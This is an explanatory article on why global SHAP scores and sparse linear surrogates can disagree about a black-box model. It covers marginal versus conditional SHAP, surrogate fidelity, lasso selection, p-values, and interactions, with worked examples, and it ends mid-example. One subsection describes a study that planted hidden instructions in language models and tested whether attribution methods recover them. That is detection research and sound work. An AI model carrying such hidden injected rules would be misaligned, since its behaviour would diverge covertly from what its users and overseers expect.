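# What feature attribution can show about a black-box model when SHAP scores and sparse surrogates disagree

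## What do global SHAP scores and sparse surrogates measure?

Feature attribution methods give each input variable, or feature, of a machine learning model a number for its contribution to the model's output. For a model that predicts house prices, the features might include floor area and distance to the nearest station. People use these methods mostly on black-box models, which are trained models whose outputs one can query but whose workings are too complex to read, such as a large neural network or a random forest of several hundred decision trees.

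SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is among the most popular of these methods. Another way to explain a black-box model is to fit a small, readable model, called a surrogate, to its outputs and study the surrogate instead. A sparse surrogate uses only a few features. Molnar's *Methods Overview* classes both approaches as post-hoc and model-agnostic, meaning that they are applied after training and need only the model's inputs and outputs.

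A feature near the top of a model's SHAP ranking may be missing from a sparse surrogate of the same model. Whether these results contradict each other depends on what each method computes.

### Dependence

A black-box model f depends on a feature if changing that feature alone changes the output for at least one setting of the other features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) discusses the Dummy axiom, which requires a feature to get an attribution of zero if changing it never changes f's output, whatever the values of the other features.

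Much depends on which combinations of feature values count. The data support is the set of combinations that the data distribution can produce. If a dataset records each person's height in both centimetres and inches, its data support lies on a single line. The extended support contains every combination possible when each feature varies independently over its own range, including a person who is 190 centimetres and 60 inches tall.

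*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives a formal test that shows the difference. A feature can be discarded over a set of inputs if any two inputs in the set that agree on all the other features get the same output. If f uses the centimetre column and ignores the inches column, the centimetre column can be discarded over the data support, because the inches column fixes its value. Over the extended support, only the inches column can be discarded. The definition of dependence given above already includes inputs outside the data support, because nobody can change the centimetres while holding the inches fixed without leaving it.

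Dependence is also a property of f, not of the world. A house-price model that has fitted noise may depend on the colour of the front door, and a poor model may not use floor area.

### Shapley values

SHAP uses a rule from cooperative game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a joint gain among players. A coalition is any subset S of the players, and a value function v gives the amount v(S) that the coalition earns by itself. A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the increase in value when that player joins.

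Suppose Ann alone earns 10, Ben alone earns 20, and the two together earn 50. If Ann starts and Ben joins, Ann contributes 10 and Ben 40. If Ben starts, he contributes 20 and Ann 30. The order matters, so Shapley's rule averages over all orders: Ann gets 20, Ben gets 30, and the shares add up to the 50 they earned. For d players, with N the set of all of them, the share of player i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

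The bracket is the marginal contribution of i to S. The fraction in front is the share of all d! orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

To apply this to a model, we treat the features as players and a single prediction as the game. For an input x, the value v(S) should be the output of f when only the features in S are known. But f needs a value for every feature, so we have to fill in the absent ones. There are two common ways to do this.

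Marginal SHAP, also called interventional, keeps the known features at their values in x and draws the absent ones from the data without regard to the known ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ for random values of the absent features. Conditional SHAP, also called observational, draws the absent features from among cases that match the known ones:

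$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

When a person's height is known to be 190 centimetres, marginal SHAP fills the inches column with the heights of randomly chosen people, while conditional SHAP always fills it with 74.8.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example in which marginal and conditional SHAP scores differ. Two features are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model outputs the value of feature 1 and does not use feature 2. When both features are 1, the output is 1, which is ½ above the average. Under marginal SHAP, learning feature 2 never changes the expected output, so feature 2 gets 0 and feature 1 gets the whole ½. Under conditional SHAP, learning feature 2 before feature 1 also reveals feature 1's value, which raises the expected output from ½ to 1. Learning it after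 feature 1 adds nothing. Feature 2's score is the average of ½ and 0, which is ¼, so it gets as much credit as the feature the model uses.

Janzing and colleagues conclude that marginal SHAP is the right version because it corresponds to setting the algorithm's inputs by hand. Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on the purpose. They prefer marginal SHAP for a loan applicant who wants to know what would change a bank's decision, and conditional SHAP for a biologist who cares about the genes behind a drug response rather than any particular fitted model. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two value functions agree in general only when the features are mutually independent.

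Some of the confusion goes back to *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the name SHAP. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already brought Shapley values into machine learning in 2010 and 2014, but wide adoption followed the 2017 paper, according to the textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*. The 2017 paper defined SHAP values by the conditional expectation, which is hard to estimate, and then approximated that expectation by assuming independent features, which gives the marginal version. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that the marginal version is more widely used in practice.

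Under either value function, the SHAP values of one prediction add up to the difference between that prediction and the average prediction, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. Their consistency property means that a feature's attribution does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition. The Shapley formula gives the only additive attribution that satisfies both properties and a technical condition on missing inputs. This theorem applies only once a value function has been chosen, so it gives no basis for choosing between marginal and conditional SHAP.

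Marginal SHAP needs no sum over coalitions when the model f is a sum of single-feature terms. Each feature then makes the same marginal contribution to every coalition it joins, so its SHAP value is its own term minus that term's average. For a linear term with coefficient β and feature mean μ, this is β(x − μ), the formula Chen and colleagues use for linear models.

SHAP explanations are called "additive" because Lundberg and Lee treat each one as a small linear model. Their Kernel SHAP algorithm computes SHAP values by a weighted linear regression whose inputs are zeros and ones marking each feature as absent or present, rather than the feature's values. A feature whose effect on f is a curve, a threshold or a spike can still have a large SHAP value, because SHAP only compares knowing the feature's value with not knowing it.

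### The global SHAP score

A SHAP value belongs to one prediction. To describe a whole model, analysts compute the SHAP values for many inputs, drop the signs and take the mean. The global SHAP score of feature i over m inputs is

$$I_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \bigl|\phi_i(x^{(k)})\bigr|$$

Without the absolute value, positive and negative contributions would cancel. The score has the same units as the model's output, so in a house-price model a score of $8,000 means that the feature moves predictions up or down by an average of $8,000, as measured by its Shapley values. The formula doesn't use the true outcomes, so global SHAP scores are as well defined for a badly wrong model as for a good one.

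Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explainable AI for Trees* that the usual bar chart of mean SHAP sizes merges how large an effect is with how common it is. A feature that shifts the prediction by 10 for one person in a hundred, and by nothing for everyone else, gets a score of 0.1. So does a feature that shifts every prediction by 0.1. In their model of mortality risk, trained on 14,407 people with 79 features each, many medical test values had a low score overall but a large effect on a few people.

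Global SHAP scores also omit the direction of a feature's effect. In *$\phi$-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) stress that a feature with a high score can have an effect that rises, falls, or does both over different parts of the feature's range. They address this with a table that lists each top-ranked feature's SHAP score beside its coefficient in a linear surrogate.

### Surrogates and how they select features

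Surrogates are older than SHAP. In the 1990s, several groups tried to extract readable rules or trees from trained neural networks. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that generates inputs, has the network classify them, and grows a decision tree that imitates the classifications. TREPAN doesn't use the network's internals, so it works on any kind of opaque model. It generates inputs using each feature's marginal distribution, much as marginal SHAP later did, so those inputs can fall outside the data support.

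Craven and Shavlik distinguished the tree's accuracy, the share of test cases it classified correctly, from its fidelity, the share on which it agreed with the network, whether or not the network was correct. On a heart-disease dataset, the extracted tree agreed with its network on 94.1 percent of cases and was correct on 81.8 percent, while the network was correct on 84.5 percent. A surrogate is meant to describe the black-box model rather than predict the original outcomes, so it should be judged by its fidelity.

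For models that output a number, counting agreements no longer works, and the usual measure of fidelity is R squared, the share of the variance of the black-box outputs that the surrogate explains. With g for the surrogate and $\bar f$ for the mean output of f,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{k}\bigl(f(x^{(k)}) - g(x^{(k)})\bigr)^2}{\sum_{k}\bigl(f(x^{(k)}) - \bar f\bigr)^2}$$

A value of 1 means perfect imitation on the sample, and 0 means that g does no better than a constant. Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, advises readers always to check such a fit measure, because there is little theoretical guarantee that a surrogate resembles its model. On simulated data with four real features and eight noise features, he fitted a sparse linear surrogate around each of three predictions of a black-box model. Their R squared values were 0.72, 0.57 and 0.40. In the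 surrogate with 0.40, a noise feature made the largest contribution, which could be due to the surrogate or to the black-box model itself.

A linear surrogate has the form α + Σβ_j x_j, and something must keep it short. The lasso does so with a penalty on the size of the coefficients. It chooses α and β to minimise

$$\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Bigl(f(x^{(k)}) - \alpha - \sum_j \beta_j x_j^{(k)}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

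The penalty grows by λ for each unit of a coefficient's absolute value, starting from zero. A coefficient therefore moves away from zero only if the feature's covariance with the residual left by the other features is larger than λ in absolute value. Otherwise the coefficient stays at exactly zero and the feature drops out. Raising λ gives a model with fewer features. Analysts usually rescale the features to equal variance first, since otherwise a change of units would change the selection.

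Forward stepwise selection is cruder than the lasso and easier to follow by hand. It starts with only a constant. Each step adds every unused feature separately, refits the model by least squares, and keeps the feature that raises R squared the most. The procedure stops at a preset number of features or when the largest available gain is too small to justify adding another. Like the lasso, it selects features for what they add linearly to those already in the model.

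### A running example

A model with a known formula makes the clash visible. Let

f = 2(X1² − 1) + X2 + 0.6·X3 + 0.4·X4

where all four features follow the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. They are independent of one another, except that X3 and X4 have a correlation of 0.95. An analyst with a real black-box model would not see this formula. Here it settles one matter in advance: f depends on all four features, since each has a term of its own that changes when the feature changes.

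Because f is a sum of one-feature terms that each average zero, the marginal SHAP value of each feature is its term. The mean of |X1² − 1| for a standard normal feature is about 0.97, and X1 scores twice that, 1.94. The mean of |X2| is about 0.80, and the scores of X3 and X4 are 0.6 and 0.4 times that number. The table also lists the conditional scores and, for each feature, the fidelity of a linear surrogate that uses only that feature. All numbers are exact for the distribution, apart from rounding.

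| Feature | Term in f | Marginal global SHAP score | Conditional global SHAP score | Fidelity alone | In the two-feature surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 2(X1² − 1) | 1.94 | 1.94 | 0 | no |
| X2 | X2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.100 | yes |
| X3 | 0.6·X3 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.096 | yes |
| X4 | 0.4·X4 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.094 | no |

Forward stepwise selection with a limit of two features goes as follows. X2 has the highest fidelity alone, so it enters first. With X2 in place, adding X3 lifts the fidelity from 0.100 to 0.197, adding X4 would lift it to 0.195, and adding X1 would leave it where it was. X3 enters, and the surrogate is complete:

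g = X2 + 0.98·X3

Its fidelity is about 0.20. Adding X4 in a third step would raise that by less than 0.002. With the penalty written as above, the lasso keeps only the same pair, X2 and X3, for any λ between 0.78 and 0.98.

So the surrogate leaves out both the feature with the highest SHAP score and the feature with the lowest. It omits X1 because a straight line cannot fit a symmetric curve, and X4 because X3 already carries nearly all of its information. Kim and colleagues use a function with the same shape as the X1 and X2 terms to prove that a feature can have the larger global SHAP score and a linear coefficient of zero. But a reader cannot tell from the list of selected features alone whether a feature is missing for the same reason as X1, for the same reason as X4, or because f ignores it.

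Both calculations are correct. The global SHAP score measures the average size of a feature's contributions to the output of f, while selection by a sparse surrogate measures how much the feature improves the fit of a model restricted in form and length, given the features already in it. This raises the question of what we can infer about whether and how f depends on a feature when its global SHAP score is large but a sparse surrogate fitted to the same outputs leaves it out.

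## How often do the two disagree in practice?

Very few studies compute global SHAP scores and fit a linear surrogate to the same black-box model. Kim and colleagues report the largest set of results. They compared two equally long lists, one of the features with the highest SHAP scores and one of the features with the largest surrogate coefficients. On the five datasets where the two methods had room to differ, an average of 23 percent of the features on the SHAP list were missing from the surrogate list, with a range of 4 to 34 percent. Many medical papers report SHAP scores beside a lasso selection, but they fit the lasso to patients' outcomes rather than to a model's outputs.

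### The φ-test

Kim and colleagues published their first procedure, the φ-test, in December 2025. It computes the global SHAP score of every feature, keeps those with high scores, and fits a linear surrogate to f(x) on them. It then uses the lasso or stepwise selection to remove features from the surrogate. Each remaining feature gets a coefficient and a p-value, the probability of an estimate at least that far from zero if the true coefficient were zero.

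In the experiments, the φ-test kept the first five features to enter the surrogate as the lasso penalty λ fell from a high value. It left out any later feature, however much that feature would have improved the fit.

Kim and colleagues ran the φ-test on four datasets, with a neural network and XGBoost as the black-box models. XGBoost adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. With XGBoost, they report a fidelity of about 65 percent on Concrete, a dataset on the strength of concrete mixtures, and 49 percent on Kin8nm, a dataset from a simulated robot arm.

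Each of these percentages is the R squared on test data of a linear model on the selected features, divided by that of the full model, so it does not measure fidelity in the sense used so far. If a black-box model explains half the variance of the outcomes and a linear model explains the other half from different features, the ratio is 100 percent, yet the two sets of predictions may be unrelated. A surrogate can also imitate a model closely without matching its accuracy, as Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease tree showed. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear surrogate reproduced a neural network's predictions of medical insurance costs with an R squared of 0.92, but predicted the actual costs less accurately than the network did. The 49 percent on Kin8nm therefore means that a linear model with five features predicts the robot arm about half as well as XGBoost does. We cannot infer from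 it how much of XGBoost's behaviour the surrogate reproduces.

The φ-test's selection clearly disagrees with the SHAP ranking on Air Quality, a dataset of pollution measurements. The global SHAP scores of the model's 12 features add up to about 1.33, and the seven features that the φ-test did not select account for 0.47 of that, or 35 percent. Those seven have an average score of 0.067, while nitrogen dioxide (NO2), which the φ-test selected, scores only 0.060. At least one unselected feature must therefore have a higher SHAP score than NO2. The lasso step must have dropped that feature and kept NO2, because an initial screen that let NO2 through would also have let through any feature with a higher score.

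NO2 has a coefficient in the surrogate, but its p-value was 0.12, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the data are too few or too scattered to rule out a true value of zero. An unselected feature, by contrast, has neither a coefficient nor a p-value, so the table contains no evidence about its linear effect.

### The φ-table

In 2026, Kim and colleagues rewrote the paper around a simpler procedure, the φ-table. It keeps the k features with the highest global SHAP scores and fits a linear surrogate to f(x) on those features by ordinary least squares. It uses no lasso or stepwise selection, and the p-values are no longer adjusted for selection. But the table now includes fidelity to f in the proper sense and how much the coefficients change when the analyst redraws the sample at random.

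Every high-scoring feature now enters the surrogate, so any disagreement must take another form. Kim and colleagues measure it by discordance, the share of the top k features by SHAP score that are not among the top k by coefficient size. In the running example with k = 2, the top features are X1 and X2 by SHAP score and X2 and X3 by coefficient size, so the discordance is 0.5. The ranking by coefficient size may differ from the order in which the lasso picks features, but both favor linear effects.

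Kim and colleagues' first experiment used artificial data with a known formula. It contained two features with linear effects, one with a symmetric curve, a pair that acted only through an interaction, a feature that merely correlated with another, a redundant mixture of other features, and one feature of pure noise. Over 100 replications, the rank correlation between SHAP scores and coefficient sizes averaged 0.46, and the discordance averaged 0.56. The surrogate always gave the linear features the correct sign. More than half of the top features were there for reasons that a linear coefficient doesn't capture. Because the formula was chosen to produce such features, the 0.56 shows how large the disagreement can get but doesn't indicate how common it is.

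In their third experiment, which is closer to ordinary use, they trained random forests on seven real datasets and averaged the results over 20 repetitions. The last column gives the share of features in the table whose 95 percent confidence interval included zero, leaving the direction of the effect unclear.

| Dataset | Fidelity | Discordance | Unclear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike Sharing | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
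| Air Quality | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| California Housing | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Concrete | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Energy Efficiency | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Airfoil Self-Noise | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Combined Cycle Power Plant | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |

The average of 23 percent leaves out the two datasets with zero disagreement, Airfoil Self-Noise and Combined Cycle Power Plant. They have only five and four usable features, respectively, so a top-five list includes every feature whichever method ranks them.

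Even on the other datasets, the disagreement looks smaller than it is because there are few features to rank. California Housing has eight, and two unrelated rankings of them would share about three of their top five on average, for a discordance of 0.38. The observed 0.29 is not far below that. Concrete and Energy Efficiency also have eight features, but there the two rankings agreed much better than chance.

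Poor fit can't be the only cause of the disagreement. A linear surrogate that misses most of a model's behaviour will also miss important features, which could explain the discordance on Bike Sharing. The surrogate there explains only 40 percent of the variance, and extending the table from three features to seven added just three percentage points. But on Air Quality the surrogate explains 96 percent of the variance, and the discordance is nearly as high. Fidelity there was already 0.955 with three features and reached only 0.961 with seven. Once a few features are in place, the others hardly affect the fit, so a surrogate can drop a feature with a sizeable SHAP score and lose almost no fidelity.

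The clearest disagreement over a single feature is in a California Housing table for a random forest that predicts house values, with a surrogate fidelity of 0.77. Average occupancy, the number of people per household, has the second-highest SHAP score, 0.194, but its standardised coefficient is only −0.028, with a confidence interval from −0.122 to 0.066. Latitude has a lower SHAP score, 0.141, but a coefficient of −0.609. An analyst using only the SHAP scores would rank occupancy above latitude, but would probably discard occupancy if using only the coefficients.

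Kim and colleagues also trained neural networks on the five larger datasets and compared the top five features under marginal SHAP with those under conditional SHAP, which they approximated by assuming normally distributed features. The two lists differed by 30 to 48 percent. On every dataset, this difference exceeded the discordance between SHAP scores and coefficients for the random forest. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but the choice between two versions of SHAP seems to matter at least as much as the choice between SHAP and a linear surrogate.

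### What the p-values measure

In a typical regression, the outcome varies even among cases with identical features, and the p-value accounts for this noise. A surrogate has no such noise because the black-box model f is deterministic. The surrogate's residual is the part of f that a linear model cannot fit.

The p-values still have a meaning, though a narrower one. The inputs are a sample from some population, and the surrogate's coefficients would come out differently for another sample. With the whole population, least squares would give the coefficients

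$$\beta^{*} = \arg\min_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(\tilde f(X) - \sum_{j}\beta_j \tilde X_j\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

where the tildes mark standardised quantities. A p-value in the φ-table tests whether one of these population coefficients is zero, given the other features in the table. The standard error comes from which inputs happened to be in the sample, combined with how badly the line fits them.

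An analyst can therefore often make a coefficient significant by querying the model on more inputs. In the running example, the coefficient of X4 is 0.4 in the surrogate that uses X2, X3 and X4. With 300 inputs, its standard error is about 0.52, and the coefficient is indistinguishable from zero. With 10,000 inputs, the standard error is about 0.09, and the same coefficient is highly significant, although f has not changed. The same thing happened in the experiments on real data. On Concrete, raising the sample from 100 to 300 inputs cut the share of features with an unclear direction from 17 percent to zero, while fidelity stayed at a little over 0.6.

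The population coefficient of X1 is exactly zero, so its p-value will usually be high however many inputs we sample, even though f depends on X1 more than on any other feature. A high p-value is therefore not evidence that the model ignores a feature.

The type of standard error also matters, because the textbook formula assumes that the residuals are equally spread everywhere, and in the running example they are largest where X1 is far from zero. The textbook standard error for X1 is too small by a factor of 2.2, and a test using it at the 5 percent level would wrongly find a linear effect about 38 percent of the time. The φ-table uses HC3, a robust formula that allows for uneven spread.

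Kim and colleagues checked the resulting 95 percent intervals in their second experiment. They kept the inputs of the seven datasets but generated new outcomes from a known formula, trained random forests on the new data, and computed reference coefficients from the full sample. The intervals contained the reference coefficient at least 97 percent of the time on six datasets, but only 75 percent on California Housing. Intervals for that dataset, such as the one for average occupancy, may be too narrow.

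Using the same data to choose features and to test them tends to make the chosen features look stronger than they are. The φ-test avoids this in its reported p-values by selecting features on one part of the sample and testing them on the other. Kim and colleagues state that the p-values in the φ-table do not account for the SHAP ranking used to pick the features.

### Planted rules in language models

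A disagreement is easier to judge when researchers have built a known behaviour into the model. *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (Sovrano, 2025) did this with five language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Each model first scored thousands of topics on 11 features, such as how common or how positive a topic is. Hidden instructions then changed how the model explained topics that met certain conditions. For example, they made it write several paragraphs about topics that were uncommon and at least moderately positive.

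Sovrano compared global SHAP scores with RuleFit, which generates many if-then rules from decision trees and uses the lasso to keep some of them. The resulting surrogate is built from rules instead of single features, and it was not very short, with over 1,000 rules for each language model.

For instructions with a single condition, SHAP and RuleFit each ranked a correct item first in 40 percent of cases. When two conditions had to hold together, SHAP did so in 40 percent of cases and RuleFit in 32 percent. For instructions that applied to disconnected ranges of a feature, such as scores of 1, 3 and 5 but not 2 or 4, the figures were 37 percent for SHAP and 27 percent for RuleFit.

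SHAP's task was easier because it only had to rank a relevant feature first, while RuleFit had to find the whole rule with the right thresholds. Even when its wording was wrong, RuleFit's top rule often covered nearly the same topics that the instruction affected, with a median correlation of 0.75 between the two sets.

Another result is stronger evidence that the lasso-based surrogate missed features that SHAP had found. Sovrano made the rule generator try features with high SHAP scores more often. Averaged over the five models, this raised the share of instructions recovered exactly as the top rule from 18 percent with equal weights to 47 percent.

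### Comparisons between separate models

Older work examined whether SHAP can find the features that matter in the data. In *Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection*, Dunn, Mingardi and Zhuo (2021) trained XGBoost models and single decision trees on the same artificial data. The trees came from CART, a classic method that adds one split at a time, and from Optimal Trees, which chooses all splits together. Dunn co-invented Optimal Trees, and all three authors worked at the company Interpretable AI.

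In Dunn and colleagues' first experiment, the outcome depended on three of six features, with true importances of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. With 5,000 data points, both kinds of tree gave the three irrelevant features almost no importance. In the SHAP scores for the XGBoost model, those features accounted for 20 percent of the total, and 32 percent when the noise in the outcomes was twice as large. Dunn and colleagues conclude that SHAP is unreliable for selecting features.

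This conclusion does not follow if the question is what XGBoost depends on. The trees were separate models of the same data, not surrogates for the XGBoost model, and a flexible model that has fitted noise does use irrelevant features. If SHAP measured that use correctly, we would expect a rise like the one from 20 to 32 percent under heavier noise.

The true importances are also on a different scale from SHAP scores, because they are shares of variance, which depend on the square of each effect. Mean absolute SHAP values for the true rule itself would be split about 0.69, 0.15 and 0.16. The scores for XGBoost in the low-noise setting were close to this, at 0.65, 0.18 and 0.17, counting only the relevant features.

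The same difficulty affects *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues, 2025), which compared several SHAP algorithms with surrogates fitted around single predictions. One task was XOR, where the answer is yes if exactly one of two conditions holds. Both features matter equally to this rule, and Ayad and colleagues report that SHAP tends to favour one of them. But in one setting, the random forest had learned the rule with only 85 percent accuracy, and by its built-in measure it relied on the features in proportions of 0.69 and 0.31. An even split would therefore have been wrong about the forest, even though it matches the rule.

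Medical studies often use the lasso and SHAP together, and their results mostly agree. In *Construction and clinical visualization application of a predictive model for mortality risk*, a study of sepsis patients, the eight variables the lasso kept were also the top eight by SHAP score. Heart rate and creatinine, which the lasso had left out, ranked ninth and tenth. In *Clinical characteristics of pyogenic liver abscess patients with multiple organ dysfunction syndrome*, the top eight variables by SHAP score were the same eight that the lasso and two other selection methods agreed on.

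Other studies apply the two methods in an order that makes disagreement impossible to see. In *Enhancing fever of unknown origin diagnosis*, the lasso first reduced the candidates to five features, and only those five received SHAP scores. *TyHGB and CVD high-risk stratification*, a study of cardiovascular risk, did the same with seven. A feature that the lasso discards never enters the black-box model, so it cannot get a high SHAP score. Counting such papers as agreement would make the two methods look more consistent than they are.

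### Checks against the model's own structure

Some researchers compare SHAP with exact facts about a model instead of with a fitted surrogate. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) did this for models that detect attacks on mobile networks, using a logic-based tool to find minimal explanations. A minimal explanation is a set of features that guarantees a prediction but would no longer do so if any feature were removed. On one dataset with 92 features, each SHAP explanation gave positive values to 20 to 25 features, while a minimal explanation needed 6 to 15. Many of the positive SHAP values may be tiny, so these counts tell us more about the length of the two kinds of explanation than about features with high scores.

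SHAP estimates can also be wrong. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) examined a small network whose connections the researchers could inspect. On average, 47 percent of the inputs that SHAP marked as relevant had only zero-weight connections to the network's hidden layer, so they could not affect the output. Exact marginal SHAP would give each of them a score of zero. Letting the SHAP software use more samples made the computation longer but reduced this share, which suggests estimation error. A reader who finds a high-scoring feature missing from a surrogate should check that the score is stable before looking for other causes.

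## Can a model rely on a feature that a linear surrogate leaves out?

A model can rely on a feature that a linear surrogate leaves out, even if the SHAP values are exact, the features are independent and the surrogate has unlimited data. A feature can account for most of the variation in a model's output and still have a linear coefficient of zero. This happens when its effect is a curve with no overall slope, or when its effect changes direction depending on another feature's value, so that the slopes cancel.

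### Curves with no overall slope

Kim and colleagues prove this with a model of two independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. X1 also has a symmetric distribution, so x and −x are equally likely. The model is

$$f(X_1, X_2) = a\,\bigl(X_1^2 - \mathbb{E}[X_1^2]\bigr) + c\,X_2$$

As in the running example, each feature's SHAP value is its own term in f. The global SHAP score of X1 is proportional to |a|, so X1 ranks first when |a| is large enough.

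For independent features, the coefficient in a linear surrogate is the feature's covariance with f divided by the feature's variance. The covariance of X1 with f is

$$\mathbb{E}[X_1 f] = a\,\mathbb{E}[X_1^3] - a\,\mathbb{E}[X_1]\,\mathbb{E}[X_1^2] + c\,\mathbb{E}[X_1]\,\mathbb{E}[X_2] = 0$$

The first term is zero because every positive value of X1³ has an equally likely negative counterpart, and the other two are zero because X1 has mean zero. So the coefficient of X1 is zero for any a, and the coefficient of X2 is c.

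The sign of a coefficient gives the direction of a feature's effect. X1's effect has no overall direction, because the output rises on one side of the curve as much as it falls on the other. Its global SHAP score can still be large because that score ignores direction.

In the running example, a is 2 and c is 1. X1 has zero covariance with f, yet its term contributes 8 of the 9.98 units of variance in the output. Adding X1² to the two-feature surrogate raises its fidelity from 0.20 to above 0.99. *Faithful to What?* proposes the R squared of a linear surrogate as a "linearity score" for a neural network. The running example would score only 0.20 even with all four features in the surrogate, so the low fidelity comes from the surrogate's linearity rather than the limit of two features.

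The coefficient of X1 is exactly zero only if the curve is centred on the feature's mean, but a sparse surrogate also drops features with small coefficients. If the lowest point of the curve moves from 0 to m, X1 gets a slope of −4m. The two-feature surrogate still omits X1 in favour of X3, whose covariance with f is 0.98, as long as m is within 0.24 standard deviations of the mean.

A feature can also stay in the surrogate and be badly described by it. Kim and colleagues consider a model with a single symmetric feature, f = aX + b(X² − E[X²]), for which the fidelity of a linear surrogate is

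$$R^2 = \frac{a^2}{a^2 + b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X^2)}$$

If X is standard normal, a = 1 and b = 2, the linear surrogate's fidelity is 1/9. Its coefficient on X is 1, which will be highly significant with enough queries. Yet the output falls as X rises for the 40 percent of inputs where X is below −0.25.

### Interactions

A linear surrogate can miss a feature with only two possible values if the feature acts through an interaction. Curvature can't be the cause, because a straight line fits any two points. Suppose X1 and X2 are independent, each is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and f = X1·X2. Changing either feature always flips the output's sign, but the least-squares linear fit to f gives both features a coefficient of zero.

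Learning X1 before X2 leaves the expected output at 0, because X2 is still equally likely to be −1 or 1. Learning X1 after X2 moves the expected output from 0 to x1·x2. The SHAP value of X1 is the average of these two contributions, ½·x1·x2. X2 has the same SHAP value, so each feature has a global SHAP score of 0.5. But the covariance of X1 with f is E[X1²·X2] = E[X2] = 0, and likewise for X2, so the best linear surrogate is the constant 0, with a fidelity of 0.

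A decision tree can represent this rule with two levels of splits, but the usual algorithms may not find that tree. CART is greedy, meaning it chooses each split for its immediate gain. Splitting on X1 produces two halves that each have a mean output of 0 and a variance of 1, just like the whole, so the gain is zero. Splitting both halves on X2 would then make the predictions perfect, but CART does not count that later gain when it evaluates the split on X1.

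*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian, 2024) proves that CART cannot distinguish the two relevant features from irrelevant ones here. The number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of features, even if the outputs contain no noise. For an algorithm that optimises all splits together, the number grows only logarithmically. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) uses the same rule to show that looking two splits ahead can be enough.

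Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian's result also covers random forests. A forest trained on many features would probably not have learned a perfectly balanced interaction, so such interactions are a more realistic concern when the black-box model is a neural network.

Most interactions are less balanced, so a linear surrogate captures part of their effect. If X2 equals 1 in 75% of cases, X1 gets a coefficient of 0.5 and the fidelity rises to 0.25. X2 still has a coefficient of zero, although its global SHAP score is 0.375.

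### Main effects and interactions

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) is a way to divide any model into the effects of single features and the effects of combinations. It writes f as

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots$$

The constant f₀ is the average output. The main effect of a feature is the average output at a given value of that feature, minus f₀. The interaction of two features is the average output at given values of both, minus f₀ and their two main effects. Larger combinations follow the same pattern. If the features are independent, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of f.

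When any one of its features is held fixed, an interaction term averages zero over the others, so it is uncorrelated with any function of a single feature. A sum of single-feature curves can therefore reproduce main effects but not interactions, and a linear surrogate can reproduce only the linear part of the main effects. A linear surrogate therefore captures none of X1's influence in the running example, which is all a main effect with no linear part, and none of the variance in X1·X2, which is all in the interaction.

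Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, sort explanation methods by how much of the interactions they assign to a feature. A pure effect includes only the main effect. A full effect adds every interaction that involves the feature. A partial effect, which is the Shapley value, divides each interaction equally among its features. For independent standard normal features and the model

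f = X1 + X2 + X3 + X1·X2 + X1·X2·X3

the effects of X1 are:

| Type of effect | Effect of X1 |
|---|---|
| Pure | x1 |
| Partial (SHAP) | x1 + ½·x1·x2 + ⅓·x1·x2·x3 |
| Full | x1 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3 |

Fumagalli and colleagues found that in an XGBoost model of California house prices, median income had almost no pure (main) effect but a strong full effect, mainly through interactions with latitude and longitude. The sizes are approximate because the dataset's features are correlated, so the variances don't add up exactly.

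The way we average SHAP values matters too. In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018), Tan, Hooker and colleagues average the signed SHAP values at each value of a feature to get a curve. They trained a neural network on a function that included the term x1·x2, with both features evenly spread between −1 and 1. The interaction did not visibly change the curves for x1 and x2, because its positive and negative contributions cancelled. The global SHAP score, which uses absolute values, would still include the interaction.

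### Regions where explanations agree

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, use interactions to explain why attribution methods disagree, and propose a way to remove the disagreement. Their example is

f = 3·X1·X2 + X3 + 2·X4

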